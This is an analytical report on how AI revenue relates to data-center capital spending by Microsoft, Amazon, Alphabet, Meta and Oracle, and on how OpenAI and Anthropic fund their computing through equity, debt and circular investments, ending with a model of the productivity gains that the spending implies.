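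Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its backlog, or roughly $281 billion, and that the rest had grown 28 percent in a year. These figures imply that OpenAI's share was about $29 billion a year earlier, when the total was $298 billion, so OpenAI accounted for around three-quarters of the increase. The rest of the backlog includes a large commitment from Anthropic, so growth among customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic was below 28 percent.

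Oracle's backlog was even more concentrated, with an OpenAI contract that press reports valued at about $300 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon in November 2025. Together the three contracts made up nearly two-fifths of the four companies' backlog. Anthropic, a large Google customer, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs.

A bank can usually pay for a cloud contract from its existing business, but an AI lab may first have to find new customers or investors. On Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, J.P. Morgan analyst Mark Murphy said some AI companies had signed contracts worth 20 times their current revenue. A cloud company that spends on the basis of such a contract is relying largely on the lab's sales forecast. In the cloud company's accounts, the spending looks like a response to demand, but for the two companies together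 it still depends on expected income.

At the end of 2024, Microsoft expected to earn about 40 percent of its backlog within 12 months. A year later, it expected to earn only about 25 percent that soon. Over that year, the part due within 12 months grew 39 percent and the part due later grew 156 percent, so near-term demand grew much more slowly than the total backlog.

Customer contracts also cover more of the useful life of chips than of buildings. Microsoft's average contract had about two and a half years left in late 2025, while the company expects to use its data centers for 15 years or more. About a third of its capex that quarter went to these long-lived assets. Even if customers had contracted for every server, that third would still have depended on future business. Microsoft also bought some of the servers for its own products and research.

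Investors didn't treat the growing backlog as a substitute for revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's shares fell nearly 5 percent in after-hours trading when the company announced its $625 billion backlog, as Azure's growth slowed and capex rose sharply.

### The DeepSeek test

In January 2025 the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed well and had reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. Investors worried that AI companies would need far fewer chips than planned, and Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent on January 27. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* notes that the $6 million covered only the final training run, and that DeepSeek had reportedly spent about $1.6 billion on its computing cluster. Still, the episode suddenly changed what investors expected, without a matching change in AI revenue.

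Three hyperscalers that budget by calendar year still planned large capex increases for 2025. The table compares their plans, as that article reports them, with Wachter and Wachter's figures for actual spending. Amazon's plan uses a slightly different definition of capex.

| Company ($ billions) | Spent in 2024 | Planned for 2025 | Spent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 105 | 132 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 75 | 91 |
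| Meta | 39 | 65 | 72 |
| Total | 175 | 245 | 295 |

The plans implied that spending would grow 40 percent, and it grew 69 percent. The companies couldn't have cut spending at once, because they had already ordered much of what they would receive in early 2025, but they had time to reduce orders for the second half of the year.

Companies were already planning some of the increase before DeepSeek's release. Axios' *Amazon's cost focus continues amid AI boom* (2024) reported in October that Amazon would spend about $75 billion that year and that Jassy expected to spend more in 2025. Meta announced its plan three days before Nvidia's shares fell, and then kept to it. Microsoft was more cautious than the other three. It expected capex to stay level for the next two quarters and to grow more slowly in the fiscal year after that.

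Jassy and Nadella both argued that cheaper AI would increase total spending on computing. Jassy compared AI with cloud storage and computing, whose prices had fallen far below what Amazon charged in 2006 while customers' total spending rose. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. If the price of using a model halves, total spending rises only if customers use the model more than twice as much.

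The episode is good evidence that companies did not adjust their building plans to short-term movements in share prices. It is less useful for telling the other explanations apart. AI revenue didn't fall, so a company that spent what it earned had no reason to cut back. A company that invested based on expected returns also had no reason to cut back if its managers, unlike its shareholders, thought cheaper models would increase demand. A sharp fall in AI revenue would have been a better test, but none occurred from 2023 to 2025.

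### What a regression would need

A researcher could try to measure the response directly by asking whether a company's capex grows faster after its AI revenue has grown faster. One version is:

*g(i, t) = a(i) + m(t) + b₁r(i, t−1) + b₂r(i, t−2) + b₃r(i, t−3) + b₄r(i, t−4) + cq(i, t−1) + e(i, t)*

Here *g* is the growth of company *i*'s capex in quarter *t*, *r* is the growth of its AI revenue in each of the four previous quarters, and *q* is its market value relative to its assets, which stands in for expected returns. The company effect *a* lets each company have its own average growth rate. The quarter effect *m* removes anything that affects all the companies equally in one quarter, such as a change in interest rates, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. If growth is measured in logarithms, the sum of the four *b* coefficients is the elasticity of capex with respect to AI revenue over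 the following year.

No published study appears to have used AI revenue to estimate how AI capital spending responds to it. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* comes closest, but it uses firms' AI betas instead of revenue, with a separate regression for each horizon from one to nine months. Using betas made it possible to study many more companies, but every beta was taken from the same day, so the results don't show how a given company responds as its AI revenue changes.

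The hyperscalers alone provide very little data. Five companies over 12 quarters give 60 capex figures. Calculating growth removes the first quarter and the four lags remove four more, which leaves 35 observations. Excluding Meta, which has almost no AI revenue, leaves 28. From these 28 observations, the regression estimates 15 numbers: four company effects, six quarter effects, four revenue coefficients and one coefficient for market value.

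Four quarters may also be too short a delay, since some buildings take two years or longer to finish. With eight lags, the regression would have no unique solution, because it would have to estimate 15 numbers from the 12 observations that remain for the same four companies.

Even a much simpler version with one lag, which has 40 observations, would be imprecise. Suppose the unexplained part of quarterly capex growth typically varies by 15 percentage points, which is plausible because one large lease can change a quarter's total. Suppose also that AI revenue growth varies by 5 points after company and quarter effects are removed. An estimated elasticity of 0.5 would then have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 1.5, which includes both no response and a response larger than one for one.

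The revenue data are a worse problem than the number of observations, because none of the four cloud sellers has published its AI revenue for every quarter. Researchers can fill the gaps by assuming steady growth between two known figures. The filled-in figures would add nothing to the estimate, because the regression can't separate growth that is the same in every quarter from the company effect.

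Adding other large companies wouldn't help much. Yu and colleagues point out that many companies adopt AI by renting it through the cloud, so their AI use has little connection with their own capex. Apple could be a useful comparison, because it is one of the largest technology companies and had no similar jump in AI spending. But it is only one company, and it doesn't publish AI revenue either.

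### Why better data might still mislead

Complete quarterly figures would not settle the question, because better models could still be driving both revenue and spending. The quarter effect removes only the part of the models' influence that all companies share. If a new OpenAI model helps Microsoft more than Amazon, Microsoft's extra revenue may appear in the regression to have caused its extra capital spending.

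Capacity also creates revenue. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in January 2025 that Azure's AI sales had beaten expectations partly because her teams had brought some capacity online weeks early. A year later she described the company's Azure forecast as a guide to how much capacity Azure would get. Azure's revenue had just grown 39 percent, and she said it would have grown more than 40 percent if Azure had received all the GPUs that arrived in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had given some of them to its own products and researchers.

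Using earlier revenue to explain later spending doesn't remove this problem. A company might decide in 2023 to build more every quarter for three years, whatever happens to sales. When its first data centers open in 2024, revenue rises, and capex rises again the next quarter as planned. A regression would find that higher revenue came before higher spending, even though the company had decided on the spending before the revenue rose. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in Google Cloud's growth. Its revenue was growing 29 percent a year in mid-2024 and 82 percent two years later (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). The new capacity may have made those sales possible, Alphabet may have correctly predicted the demand and built for it, or, most likely, both.

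Shortages can bias the estimate in either direction. When chips arrive late, a company spends less and sells less, and when deliveries recover, both rise. This makes spending and revenue look more closely connected than they are. But a shortage can also hide a real response to demand. If customers want twice as much computing and Azure can supply only 30 percent more, its revenue grows 30 percent. If Microsoft then raises its capex to serve the customers it turned away, the data will show a large increase in spending after a modest rise in sales.

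These shortages lasted through much of the period. In January 2025 Microsoft expected its AI capacity to roughly match near-term demand by June. In October it said the shortage would continue until at least June 2026. Its reported AI revenue in those quarters therefore reflected Microsoft's capacity more than customer demand.

Looking only at surprises avoids some of these problems. Managers had already planned for the revenue they expected, so the test is whether they changed their spending plans when revenue differed from their forecasts. Microsoft's calls provide two cases. In January 2025 its AI revenue was higher than expected, but it planned level spending for two quarters and slower growth after that. In October 2025 Azure's AI revenue was about as expected, but Microsoft now forecast that capex would grow faster in the current fiscal year than in the previous one, after earlier forecasting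 slower growth. Hood attributed the change to accelerating demand and a growing backlog.

Microsoft's spending plan did not move with the surprise in AI revenue in either case. The January surprise came partly from capacity that opened early, so it was a poor measure of demand, and by October the ordinary Azure business was also doing better than expected. Two earnings calls at one company are weak evidence, but they suggest that new contracts and unmet demand influenced Microsoft's plans more than the AI revenue it had just earned.

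## How companies and labs paid for the spending

Through the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers as a group earned enough cash to pay for all their building, and nearly all of that cash came from businesses that were already large before the AI boom. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such businesses. Their income came almost entirely from AI and did not cover their computing bills, so they depended on investors and lenders.

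### Cash from older businesses

The table shows the five hyperscalers' total capex and total operating cash flow, both taken from their annual reports. It uses the same accounting years as Wachter and Wachter's totals.

| $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 287 | 363 | 470 | 577 |
| Capex | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 |
| Capex as a share of operating cash flow | 54% | 41% | 48% | 66% |
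| Cash left over | 132 | 213 | 244 | 196 |

In 2025, Microsoft spent 47 percent of its operating cash flow on capex, Alphabet 55 percent, Meta 62 percent and Amazon 94 percent. Oracle's capex slightly exceeded its operating cash flow.

Very little of this cash can have come from AI sales. On the broad series, the four cloud sellers earned about $41 billion from AI in 2025. Even if serving those customers had cost nothing, AI would have supplied only 7 percent of the group's operating cash flow. The central estimate of AI capital spending that year is $300 billion, so at least $259 billion had to come from other sources. Most of it came from search and social media advertising, online shopping, office software and ordinary cloud services. Counting AI's contribution to ad sales would not raise AI's share much.

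Amazon reported operating income of $80.0 billion in 2025, of which $45.6 billion came from AWS and $34.3 billion from its retail businesses. Its AI revenue that year was roughly $9 billion before any costs, so most of AWS's profit must have come from ordinary cloud customers.

From 2023 to 2025 the five companies' capex rose by $231 billion and their operating cash flow by $214 billion. AI revenue contributed at most $36 billion of the extra cash. The timing at Amazon also doesn't fit well with the idea that the companies spent what they earned. The table uses Amazon's results for 12-month periods.

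| Amazon, year ending ($ billions) | Operating cash flow | Net spending on property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 71.7 | 50.3 | 21.4 |
| September 2024 | 112.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |

In the year to September 2024, Amazon's operating cash flow grew by $41 billion and its capital spending by $15 billion. The following year, operating cash flow grew by $18 billion and capital spending by $51 billion. A one-year delay in spending the extra cash could explain this pattern, but it doesn't explain the 12 months to June 2026, when Amazon's capital spending exceeded its entire operating cash flow.

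### What a link between cash and investment would mean

Fazzari and colleagues took a strong link between a company's cash flow and its investment as a sign that the company had trouble raising outside money. Kaplan and Zingales disagreed, and their 1997 paper gives a theoretical reason why a company with easier access to money can show a stronger link.

Suppose a company builds until the expected return on its next project equals the cost of the last dollar it has to raise. Let *b* be how fast the expected return falls as the company builds more, and *c* how fast the cost of outside money rises as it raises more. Then:

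*extra investment per extra dollar of cash = c / (b + c)*

If outside money always costs the same as the company's own, *c* is zero and extra cash doesn't change investment. If the return falls by 0.1 percentage points with each additional $1 billion of building, and the cost of outside funds rises by 0.1 points with each $1 billion raised, an extra dollar of cash adds 50 cents of investment. A larger *c* strengthens the link between cash and investment, which so far supports Fazzari and colleagues.

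But *b*, the rate at which returns fall, matters just as much. If a second company's borrowing costs rose only half as fast, by 0.05 points, and its returns also fell half as fast, the result would be the same 50 cents. If its returns fell more slowly still, its investment would follow its cash more closely than the first company's, even though it could borrow more easily. A cloud company that thinks demand for AI is almost unlimited has a very small *b*, so its investment could follow its cash closely even if it had no trouble borrowing.

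Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in 2000 that a company may build up cash because it expects trouble raising money later, so a large balance does not prove that it is unconstrained. This is a fair point about small manufacturers, but it is harder to apply to companies that were returning cash to shareholders. The five hyperscalers spent $115.7 billion on dividends and share buybacks in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures in Ehsan's *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (2026). A company that needed this money for data centers could have stopped its buybacks.

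On Fazzari and colleagues' view, the cash from an extra $1 billion of AI revenue in 2024 or 2025 would have done little to increase building by Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, because they already had plenty. It would probably have mattered more to Oracle, which had no cash left over. The extra revenue could still have changed the other three companies' expectations. If Kaplan and Zingales are right, a close link between capex and cash flow after 2025 would not by itself show that the companies can't raise money.

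Cash also can't be the whole explanation for the yearly figures. Operating cash flow rose by about $75 billion in 2023, while capex fell by $5 billion. Capex then rose by 71 cents for each extra dollar of operating cash flow in 2024, and by $1.45 in 2025. In the formula, an extra dollar of cash adds at most a dollar of investment, so something else must have made building more attractive in 2025, probably higher expected returns.

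### Borrowing before the cash ran out

The hyperscalers turned to lenders well before their combined operating cash flow fell short of their capital spending. They had long carried less debt than other American companies because their profits paid for their investment, according to the BIS's January 2026 bulletin. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (BIS, 2026) reports that they sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly with terms of over five years. Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts their debt issuance at $136 billion in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026.

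The companies' 2025 debt was about a third as large as their capex. Advisor Perspectives describes it as financing that share, but as a group they did not need it to pay for construction. By Ehsan's figures, they had $143.5 billion left after capex in the first nine months of 2025, enough to cover the $115.7 billion they paid to shareholders. The borrowing let them keep up those payments, hold more cash and prepare for larger bills in 2026. Oracle had no surplus, so its need to borrow was more immediate.

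Another growing source is private credit, or loans that investment funds negotiate directly with a borrower and usually hold until repayment. According to a BIS bulletin, such loans to AI companies grew from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, or nearly 8 percent of all private credit. The bulletin defines AI companies broadly, including data analysis and cloud software firms, so not all of this money went into data centers. It estimates the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

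Private lenders charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a standard interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. Shareholders, meanwhile, were valuing AI companies as if they would earn exceptional profits. The BIS concludes that lenders may be underestimating the risk or shareholders may be overestimating future income. The loan rates and share prices can also be consistent, because a lender earns nothing extra when a company is spectacularly successful. If AI companies are more likely both to fail and to make a fortune, their shares could be expensive while their loans carry an ordinary or even a high interest rate.

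Outside financing can cost a company more than issuing its own bonds. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that the company that owns the site of Meta's Hyperion project borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 at 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on ordinary bonds. Meta will pay the difference, more than $5 billion of interest over the life of the debt, through higher rent. The project is about 90 percent debt, while Meta's own debt was 25 percent of its capital by book value.

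Meta borrowed at a high interest rate even though a cheaper loan was available. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet and protect its credit rating and share price. Investors value Meta like a software company, and tens of billions of dollars of new debt might make it less attractive to them. The high interest rate is therefore poor evidence that Meta was short of funds.

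Hyperion is part of a much larger shift toward commitments that companies keep off their balance sheets. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the credit rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets. The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the company owes payments much like a borrower but reports little of the debt. As these commitments grow, comparing capex with operating cash flow will understate how much the companies depend on outside money.

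### Spending overtakes cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' cash capex would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of that year. It extended the growth rates since the second quarter of 2023, about 70 percent a year for capex and 23 percent for operating cash flow. Starting the cash flow trend earlier moved the crossing to between the second and fourth quarters. Adjusting for seasonality, which matters because Amazon collects so much cash around Christmas, delayed the crossing by about a quarter.

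Capex overtook operating cash flow on time or slightly early. Advisor Perspectives found that it had already begun to do so by the second quarter. According to Ehsan, the five companies had $556.9 billion in capex and $542.9 billion in operating cash flow over the first nine months of 2026. Capex had never been the larger of the two in his data, which go back to 2011.

The projections for individual companies were less accurate. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, collected the third-quarter results of the four that report by calendar quarter.

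| Company | Epoch AI's projected crossing | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +18.6 |

Oracle's free cash flow had turned negative before Epoch AI made its projection. Alphabet's was negative in the second quarter of 2026, about three quarters ahead of the projection, and Meta's turned negative a year ahead. A single quarter's cash flow can be unrepresentative, though. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine in the third quarter and was building up stocks of TPUs to sell. Without the fine, its free cash flow would still have been almost $4 billion below zero. Microsoft's free cash flow was positive partly because late deliveries from outside data center suppliers kept its spending below plan.

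Ehsan's figures also show why capex overtook operating cash flow so soon. Dividends and buybacks of $115.7 billion were 27.4 percent of operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2025, so operating cash flow was about $422 billion. Subtracting the $143.5 billion surplus over capex gives capex of about $279 billion. A year later, capex had doubled, while operating cash flow had grown 29 percent. Operating cash flow was growing faster than Epoch AI's trend, but capex had accelerated even more. According to The Next Web (2026), Wall Street's average forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

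The companies spent about $278 billion more on capex than in the same months of 2025. Higher operating cash flow paid for 43 percent of the increase. A drop in buybacks, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, covered another quarter. Dividends rose slightly, by an amount equal to 1 percent of the capex increase, so about a third of the increase had to come from savings, new debt and new shares. From 2023 to 2025, growth in operating cash flow had equaled 93 percent of the growth in capex.

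The BIS bulletin had predicted the move toward debt, but described selling shares as something that might be slow and expensive. Alphabet still raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Microsoft borrowed while it still had cash to spare. In late October it sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in US dollars since 2017, and told investors to expect capital spending of over $50 billion in the next quarter.

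None of these companies was close to running out of money. Meta alone held more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But its shares fell 7 percent after it reported its results, and Alphabet's fell more than 12 percent. When its share price is lower, a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Investors' opinion of AI spending had little effect on hyperscalers' building plans in early 2025, when the DeepSeek scare hit chip stocks. It could matter much more when investors are paying for a third of each year's increase in spending.

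### The labs' computing bills

The next table sets OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing bills beside their revenue and the new equity they announced.

| $ billions | Revenue | Computing bill | Bill per dollar of revenue | New equity announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | about 6 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 1.3 | 40 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 4 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 16.5 |
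| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 0.5 | 95 |

OpenAI's 2025 computing bill is what it paid Microsoft. Anthropic's 2024 bill is based on Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), which reports that the company's computing costs tripled to $7.33 billion in 2025. OpenAI's 2024 bill is an estimate based on Epoch AI's finding that Anthropic's bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. The figures for the first half of 2026 are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The equity column lists the main funding rounds by announcement date, though some of the money arrived later.

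OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Investors covered the loss, except for the part that came from non-cash costs such as stock-based pay.

Between 2024 and 2025 each lab's computing bill rose by about $1.20 for every added dollar of revenue. This is far below the hyperscalers' marginal spending ratio of 7, mainly because the labs' figure covers a year's rent, while the hyperscalers' covers the purchase of machines that last for several years. The increase was still more than a lab could afford on its own, because it exceeded all of the lab's new revenue.

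In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company bought less computing capacity than its growth seemed to justify because a lab has to commit to capacity a year or two before using it. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but if the company bought enough capacity for that growth to continue and the revenue came a year late, it could go bankrupt.

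Suppose a lab with $10 billion of revenue expects $100 billion the next year and commits to $80 billion of computing. If revenue grows only fivefold, to $50 billion, the lab is $30 billion short. If it commits to $40 billion, it can pay even at that level of revenue, but it will have to turn customers away if demand grows tenfold. A cautious lab therefore bases its spending on a low revenue forecast. Recent sales influence that forecast, so revenue can strongly affect spending even when the cash comes from elsewhere.

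Over the next two quarters, Anthropic's revenue ran far ahead of such a plan. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 the company took in about 67 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, which implies a computing bill of about $3 billion. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $11.6 billion and the computing bill was $5.6 billion. The bill had risen by only about 27 cents for each added dollar of revenue, probably because Anthropic couldn't get more capacity quickly. Its free cash flow for the half year was about $3.45 billion.

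Anthropic's commitments responded much more strongly. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure. Its revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. In April, according to Epoch AI, it signed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. By October it had $630 billion in contracts, of which it could not cancel $441 billion, or 70 percent. The amount it could not cancel was more than nine times its May run rate of $47 billion.

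This is the clearest case of revenue rising before spending plans did. The revenue may not have caused all of the new commitments, though, because better coding models could have persuaded both customers and Anthropic's managers to spend more. This case also came after 2025, so it is weak evidence about spending from 2023 to 2025.

A lab's spending can also rise without any new construction. Your AI Reference (2026), citing the prospectus of xAI's parent, SpaceX, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for Colossus 1, a data center that xAI had already built and filled with chips for its own use. The deal leads to new investment only if xAI uses the income to build more or has to replace the capacity it gave up.

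### From revenue to equity and credit

Revenue also helps a lab raise money beyond what its customers pay, most simply by selling shares. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* calculates was 20.5 times its revenue run rate. Anthropic sold just under 7 percent of the company and received $1.38 for each dollar of its run rate.

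*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion. Its annualized revenue, or run rate, had just passed $5 billion, so the valuation was around 36 times the run rate, and Anthropic raised about $2.60 for each dollar of it. Investors were paying for expected growth. The multiple changes over time, and if growth slows, it can fall quickly enough that a lab raises less money even though its revenue is higher.

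OpenAI raised money on a similar scale, $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. According to Epoch AI, revenue and funding together let both labs expand their computing faster than the rest of the industry.

Labs can also get lenders to pay for capacity before it earns anything. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. About $34.5 billion will buy TPU systems, and $15.2 billion will pay for five data centers. Lenders arranged much of this in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. When the company announced the expansion, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, less than a fifth of the debt.

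The chip financing works as follows:

1. Anthropic signs a five-year lease on the TPU systems.
2. A company set up for this deal borrows from investment funds and banks and buys the systems in about 16 stages as they arrive.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom can take over the lease or have the systems sold. It then covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

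The other $4.5 billion has no support from Broadcom, and its lenders are repaid last. They demanded 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected portion, which is $24 billion. The difference on that portion comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise can save at most that amount, because the protected lenders are also repaid first, which also lowers their rate.

Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the data centers, and Anthropic will pay Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google will cover part of the lenders' losses. Even with Google's support, the debt at one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75 percent interest, perhaps because lenders worry about construction delays and the limits on that support.

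Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth. The deals support this for Anthropic, but they are weaker evidence that lenders trust AI revenue. Only 13 percent of the chip debt had no guarantor and depended on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips. For the rest, lenders relied largely on Broadcom. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that labs also depend on other companies' credit in the ordinary cloud contracts that supply most of their computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit ratings, so in effect they rely on the hyperscalers' ability to borrow.

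A dollar of lab revenue can support several dollars of building when shareholders expect fast growth and a rich supplier will guarantee the debt. If either condition fails, the same dollar may cover only part of an existing computing bill.

### Circular financing

Some of the money that labs raise comes from the companies that sell them computing. Amazon, for example, committed $4 billion to Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, when AWS became Anthropic's main provider of cloud computing and training. Amazon recorded Anthropic's payments for AWS as revenue. Grogan calls the pattern circular because the investor and the supplier are the same company.

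When a cloud company invests in a lab that buys its computing, the company's capital spending can seem to respond to revenue when it doesn't. Suppose Amazon invests $4 billion in a lab, which spends all of it on AWS within a year, and Amazon builds $10 billion of data centers to serve the lab. Payments from outside customers don't change. A researcher who compares Amazon's AI revenue with its capex will find $10 billion of extra spending and $4 billion of extra revenue, a marginal spending ratio of 2.5. But both increases came from Amazon's decision to back the lab. If the researcher used that ratio as a feedback strength, they would wrongly predict that $4 billion from new outside customers would also cause $10 billion of building.

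Several billion dollars of the cloud companies' AI revenue in 2024 and 2025 probably depended on investors' money, including money the cloud companies had invested themselves. Anthropic's computing bills for those two years came to about $9.8 billion and its revenue to about $5 billion, so investors must have paid for at least about half of the computing. Amazon, one of the largest of those investors, had AI revenue of roughly $13 billion over the same period. Some of Anthropic's payments went to Google, which had also invested in it, and nobody can say which investor's money paid which bill.

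A total that counts only payments by final customers avoids this problem, so it is the better measure for testing whether demand from outside the industry led to building.

Grogan argues that circular financing drove up the labs' valuations and training costs, and that the arrangement was collapsing by March 2026. Anthropic's later results fit this poorly. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was almost twice its computing bill, so its customers could have paid for all of the computing. Circular financing still grew. InterCapital reports that Amazon committed up to another $25 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, while Dina puts Anthropic's spending commitments to Amazon at $110 billion. Even if Anthropic spent the full $25 billion at Amazon, it would cover less than a quarter of those commitments, and customers and other investors would have to pay the rest.

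Rising valuations can also distort Amazon's profits. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mainly because its investments in Anthropic rose in value. Its net income for the quarter was $62.6 billion. A gain on shares Amazon still holds brings in no cash, so comparing capex with net income would overstate how much new money it had for data centers. Its free cash flow for the year to June was negative.

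## What future returns the spending implies

AI revenue covered so little of the cost of building data centers from 2023 to 2025 that managers must have expected the data centers to earn far more later. Wachter and Wachter have made the main attempt to estimate how much more, using revealed preference, a method that infers what people believe from what they choose to buy. They find that the five hyperscalers' spending through 2027 makes sense only if AI has made these companies about 2.7 times as productive. But three-quarters of that spending was a forecast when they published in June 2026. For 2024 and 2025, the same formula gives only about 1.4 times.

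### From productivity to investment

The model divides the economy into an AI sector, which in practice means the five hyperscalers, and everything else. The AI sector's output depends on its capital, *K*, and its productivity, *z*:

*output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)*

Doubling the capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, so each extra dollar of equipment earns less than the one before. Under the paper's investment rule, companies stop building when the last dollar earns only the required return plus depreciation, which Wachter and Wachter set at 15 percent and 25 percent a year. The last dollar therefore has to bring in 40 cents a year:

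*(1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) = 0.15 + 0.25*

The left side depends only on the ratio of productivity to capital. If *z* doubles, *K* must also double to bring the return back to 40 cents, so the amount of capital companies want rises in proportion to productivity.

Suppose a boom in the model suddenly raises productivity 2.7-fold while the companies still have the same machines. The return on the last dollar jumps from 40 cents to about 77 cents. Building is now very profitable, and remains so until the companies have 2.7 times as much capital. An economist who sees capital grow 2.7-fold can therefore infer the size of the boom.

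The 15 percent figure doesn't affect the result as long as it is the same before and after the boom. If investors began to accept a lower return, companies would build more even without any gain in productivity.

### The calculation

Wachter and Wachter assume that in 2022 the companies spent just enough to replace equipment as it wore out. The companies spent $155 billion that year, and a quarter of their capital wears out each year, so they must have started with 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital.

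From 2024 to 2027 their total spending comes to $2,452 billion. In the simplest version of the model, the companies do all their catching up in 2024 and afterward only replace what wears out. If productivity rises by a factor of *x*, then:

*620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x] = 2,452*

Inside the brackets, 0.25 is the replacement of old equipment in 2024, *x* − 1 is the expansion, and the last term is three years of replacement for the larger stock. Solving for *x* gives:

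*x = (2452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7*

At that factor, the companies' capital grows to about $1,670 billion. To earn 40 cents per dollar of capital, they have to bring in about $670 billion a year before depreciation, up from about $250 billion. The increase of roughly $420 billion is nearly ten times what owners of AI computing earned from AI in 2025, although better advertising and ordinary cloud services could supply part of it.

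In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter says the companies' earnings have to rise by roughly the same factor as their productivity, and that this should happen by 2030. She thinks a threefold rise would be unusual for many large public companies at once, though not for a single one.

The 2.7 figure applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3 percent of American output before the boom. A boom of this size would raise the sector's share to 8 percent and add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also consider further booms of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in 2029 and another in 2030. One more would raise the total gain to 20 points, and two would raise it to 58. They chose those odds to represent maximum uncertainty and did not derive them from the spending data.

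The same formula gives a separate factor for each company:

| Company | Capex in 2022 ($ billions) | Capex, 2024–27 ($ billions) | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 |
| All five | 155 | 2,452 | 2.7 |

Much of the variation comes from the starting year. Amazon's factor is low partly because it was spending heavily on warehouses in 2022, while Oracle's is high because its spending started so low. If Oracle's starting point were the $9 billion it spent in its 2023 fiscal year, its factor would fall from 6.1 to about 3.6.

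### What the spending through 2025 implies

Only $607 billion of the $2,452 billion had been spent by the end of 2025. Another $755 billion was a forecast for 2026, based mostly on the companies' guidance. The remaining $1,090 billion was Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027, based on signed contracts, leases and recent growth. No company had given formal guidance for that year. The two forecasts make up 75 percent of the total.

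Using only 2024 and 2025, with one year of replacement after the expansion instead of three, the formula gives:

*x = (607/620 + 0.75) / 1.25 ≈ 1.4*

This calculation is this report's own, not the paper's. The factor rises as the period gets longer, from 1.1 for 2024 alone to 1.4 through 2025, 2.0 through 2026 and 2.7 through 2027. If a single boom had happened before 2024 and companies had adjusted to it at once, the factor would be the same for all four periods.

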